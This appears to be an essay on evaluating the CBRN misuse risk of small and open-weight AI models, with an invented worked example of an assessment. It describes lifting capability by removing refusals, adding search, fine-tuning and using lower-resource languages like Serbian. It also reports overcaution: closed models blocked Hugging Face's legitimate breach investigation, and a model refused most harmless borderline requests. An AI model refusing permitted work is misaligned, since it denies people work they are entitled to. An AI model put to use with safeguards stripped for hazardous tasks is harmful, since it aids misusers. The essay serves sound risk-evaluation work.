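| Gemma 2 and 3 | Multiple-choice questions on CBRN-related knowledge | Scores, a larger model for comparison, refusal counts | Low knowledge; for Gemma 3, also the existence of larger open models |
| Gemma 4 | Whether answers broke Google's content policies | Any published CBRN result | Good behaviour, and a general weighing of benefits and risks |
| Apertus 1.5 | Hand-written weapons scenarios, with and without refusals | Biological and nuclear weapons, search, further training | Confused answers that added nothing to a web search |

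The July 2026 report on Gemma 4 makes no statement like the earlier ones about low CBRN knowledge. Google DeepMind tested whether the models produced content that its policies forbid, including hate speech, harassment and instructions for causing real-world harm. It ran these tests without safety filters and found few violations at any model size. But the tests measure a model's tendency to produce such content, which people can change after downloading the model.

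Google DeepMind also says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, and it cites its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It may therefore have tested CBRN knowledge without publishing the results. The company says it shares models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks, but readers have to take that on trust for CBRN risks.

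In the report, search raised the 31-billion-parameter model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 19.5% to 26.5%. It raised the score of the mixture-of-experts version, which has 26 billion parameters in total, from 8.7% to 17.2%. Google could have run the same comparison on harmless chemistry questions, which would have been much more informative about misuse than the policy tests.

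Xu and colleagues provide a more useful assessment, which includes versions of the models without refusals. They specify the attacker as a moderately skilled person working at home who asks the model for knowledge. They left out biological and nuclear weapons because they thought such a person could not get the equipment or components, and they did not consider these weapons a main concern for models of this size.

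The testers held repeated conversations with the models in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and compared the answers with the results of a quick web search. The models refused less often in Serbian, for which they had less training text, but the testers still judged that the answers added nothing to what is already on the web.

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor answers to "concept collapse", which seems to mean that the models run related ideas together. Their other results make this plausible. On short questions about real people, places and things, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 15.2% of the time, wrong 71.5%, and declined to answer the rest. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 23.3% of the time and wrong 59.6%. A model with this record would often give answers that look realistic but are false.

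How far the verdict can be trusted depends on why the models confuse things. If they do so because they learned too little about each one, a correct document in the prompt might be enough to fix the problem. The tests did not include documents, so the verdict is much weaker for someone who connects the model to a search engine. Removing the refusals may also have damaged the models, in which case an undamaged version would do better.

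The one benchmark score on hazardous knowledge adds little. The smaller Apertus model scored 53.5% on WMDP, or 38% after correcting for guessing, and the larger one scored 56.7%. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 1,987 of its 3,668 questions on cybersecurity and only 408, or 11%, on chemistry. If the score covers all three parts, a model could do 20 points worse in chemistry and lose only about 2 points overall, so the score can't show whether the model has a gap in chemistry.

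The smaller model trails the larger one by 3.2 points on WMDP and by 6.6 points on MMLU, a domain gap of −3.4 points, so it is not especially ignorant about the WMDP subjects taken together. Xu and colleagues say their results are consistent with limited capability being the model family's main defence against misuse. On these numbers, the limit is general, and better training could raise it in all subjects at once.

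Outsiders can't check much of the weapons testing. Xu and colleagues withheld their criteria because publishing them could help people misuse models, which is reasonable, and they offer the full review on request. They also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against CBRN threats, but their account of the weapons tests does not include its findings. Including an outside laboratory's verdict, even in one sentence, would be the easiest way to strengthen a statement whose details have to stay private.

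*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in light of their particular risks. Only one of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met all four, and most met none. Developers also lack a commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which reviews practices in several countries.

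### Small closed models

The developer of a closed model can also choose safeguards that match the model's abilities. Many large companies have policies that work this way. They test a model for dangerous capabilities, and if it crosses a defined threshold, they have to add specific safeguards or restrict who can use it.

Anthropic applied such a policy to a lighter model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025. It said its tests had found only a limited risk that the model would help with CBRN weapons, and released it under AI Safety Level 2. It released the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the stricter Level 3, which adds filters against CBRN misuse and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic does not publish the size of Haiku, which may well have more than 30 billion parameters. The decision also covers only Haiku 4.5, since a successor of the same size could be much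 more capable.

The same principle leads to stricter safeguards when a model improves. According to the notice shown when Opus 5.5 blocked the biology question on bede.im, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Such safeguards can also block harmless work. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed models to investigate a break-in on its servers, the models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

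The developer of a closed model can correct a wrong judgement about its risk after release. Anthropic found accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons, banned and reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If Anthropic had underestimated Haiku, it could have added filters the next day. A low CBRN score that justifies lighter safeguards on a closed model therefore does not by itself justify publishing the weights of a similar model.

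The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in James Zhang's 2026 paper *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Anthropic ran into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, one of its most capable models. After extensive testing, it could not rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

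Misuse risk is easier to judge for small models. If a model still fails at harmless versions of a task after testers have removed its refusals, connected it to a search engine and trained it further, that is fair evidence that it would not help much with the real task. It isn't proof, because someone else may find a better way to improve the model's performance. But it is stronger evidence than a closed-book score, which doesn't show how the model would perform with all the help testers could give it.

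### An invented case

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with 8 billion parameters. The developer tested the model on 500 harmless four-option chemistry questions, and it got 200 (40%) right. The developer writes in a draft statement, "The model knows little chemistry and is therefore safe to release." An assessor checks this claim. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Result | What happens to the conclusion |
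|---|---|---|
| Count refusals | The model declined 60 of the 500 questions | The true score could be anywhere from 40% to 52% |
| Take the model's preferred option on those 60 | 25 more correct answers, for a score of 45% | "Knows little" survives, in a weaker form |
| Compare with a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family | 68% in chemistry; in general knowledge, 72% against 58% | The model has a domain gap, but size explains most of its low score |
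| Add search | 61% for the small model, 75% for the larger one | The model's ignorance no longer limits its users much |
| Add ordinary training in chemistry, and keep search | 66% for the small model | The draft statement has lost its main support |
| Test existing open models the same way | 64 to 69% for three of similar size; 74% for one with 30 billion parameters | The release adds little, because others are as good |

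The refusals hid some of what the model had learned. If the model had answered all 60 declined questions correctly, it would have scored 260 out of 500, or 52%. After correcting for guessing, the actual score of 45% becomes 27%, and the developer's original score becomes 20%.

The model scored 23 points below the larger model in chemistry and 14 points below it in general knowledge, so the domain gap is 9 points. If each score comes from 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 4.3 points, and the 95% range runs from about 1 to 17. The gap is probably real, but it could be trivial or large. The result helps explain why the model scored badly and suggests that a larger model from the same developer would do much better, but it doesn't change the estimate of risk.

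Search makes the largest difference. It raises the small model's score by 16 points, to only 7 points below the larger model's closed-book score. Search adds only 7 points to the larger model's score, so the gap between the two narrows from 23 points to 14. Further training adds another 5 points. A determined person might get more out of the model than the assessor did, so 66% is a lower limit on what someone could achieve with it.

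Before the last check, the assessor has no argument left for the release. The model answers two thirds of the questions correctly with the right search tool and training, and nobody knows what that would let a misuser do. The last check provides an argument by comparing the model with those already available. Three open models of similar size already do about as well with the same search tool and training, and a model that runs on a gaming card does better. The release therefore adds little for someone who wants a private model, and anyone willing to rent a model can do better still.

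The outcome could easily have been different. If the older models had scored around 50% with search and training, the new one would have scored 16 points higher than anything else that runs on the same laptop. The developer could not have relied on the new model's low closed-book score or on the availability of comparable models. It would have had to test the model with people, possibly keeping the weights closed in the meantime.

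The assessor could defend this conclusion: "In December 2026, with search and further chemistry training, this model did no better on harmless chemistry questions than open models that already run on the same hardware. We therefore expect its release to add little to what people can do in chemistry, although we have not tested this with people." This argument does not rely on the low score that the developer started with.

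### What to report

Readers can check a claim like that only if the developer publishes the evidence for it. A sound statement about a small model's knowledge and misuse risk would include the following.

- **Tests and scores.** The statement should name each test and give the number of questions, the format, the score for each subject and its margin of error. The difficulty of the questions also matters. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that are supposed to matter most for real risks. A total that mixes easy and hard questions can hide such gains.
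- **The reference model.** The developer should name the larger model it used for comparison and give its size, its family and its reasoning setting.
- **Refusals.** The developer should count them separately from errors, and say how the model did once it no longer refused. The number can be large. After its final training, the smaller Apertus model refused 81.5% of a set of borderline requests, many of them harmless, compared with 3.6% at an earlier stage. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that separates requests a model should decline from 144 harmless biology prompts it should always answer. The 52 models it covers differed by more than 90 percentage points in how they handled the first group. Chemistry needs a similar set of harmless prompts.
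- **Search.** The statement should describe the tools and documents the model had, and give its scores with and without them.
- **Further training.** It should say how much training the testers gave the model, on what kind of text, and how much the scores rose. If nobody tried, it should say so, and the conclusion should cover only people who use the model as released.
- **The assumed misuser.** James Zhang proposes six attributes for describing one: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. This would prevent a developer from choosing, after seeing the results, the kind of misuser the model helps least.
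- **The baseline.** The developer should list the alternatives it considered, including the best existing model that runs on the same hardware. It should also compare the model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a particular date in the past, so that a series of small additions does not go unnoticed.
- **The date.** Scores from a test with search go out of date as search tools improve, and comparisons with other open models go out of date within months.
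- **What would reopen the question.** Examples include a modified version that scores much higher, a trial in which the model helps novices more than a search engine does, or a successor trained on different data. The conditions should be specific enough for an outsider to notice when one of them has come true. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* takes this approach to a larger question, with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen. Reopening the question won't bring the weights back, but the developer can warn hosting sites, publish a correction and hold back the next model until it has run better tests.
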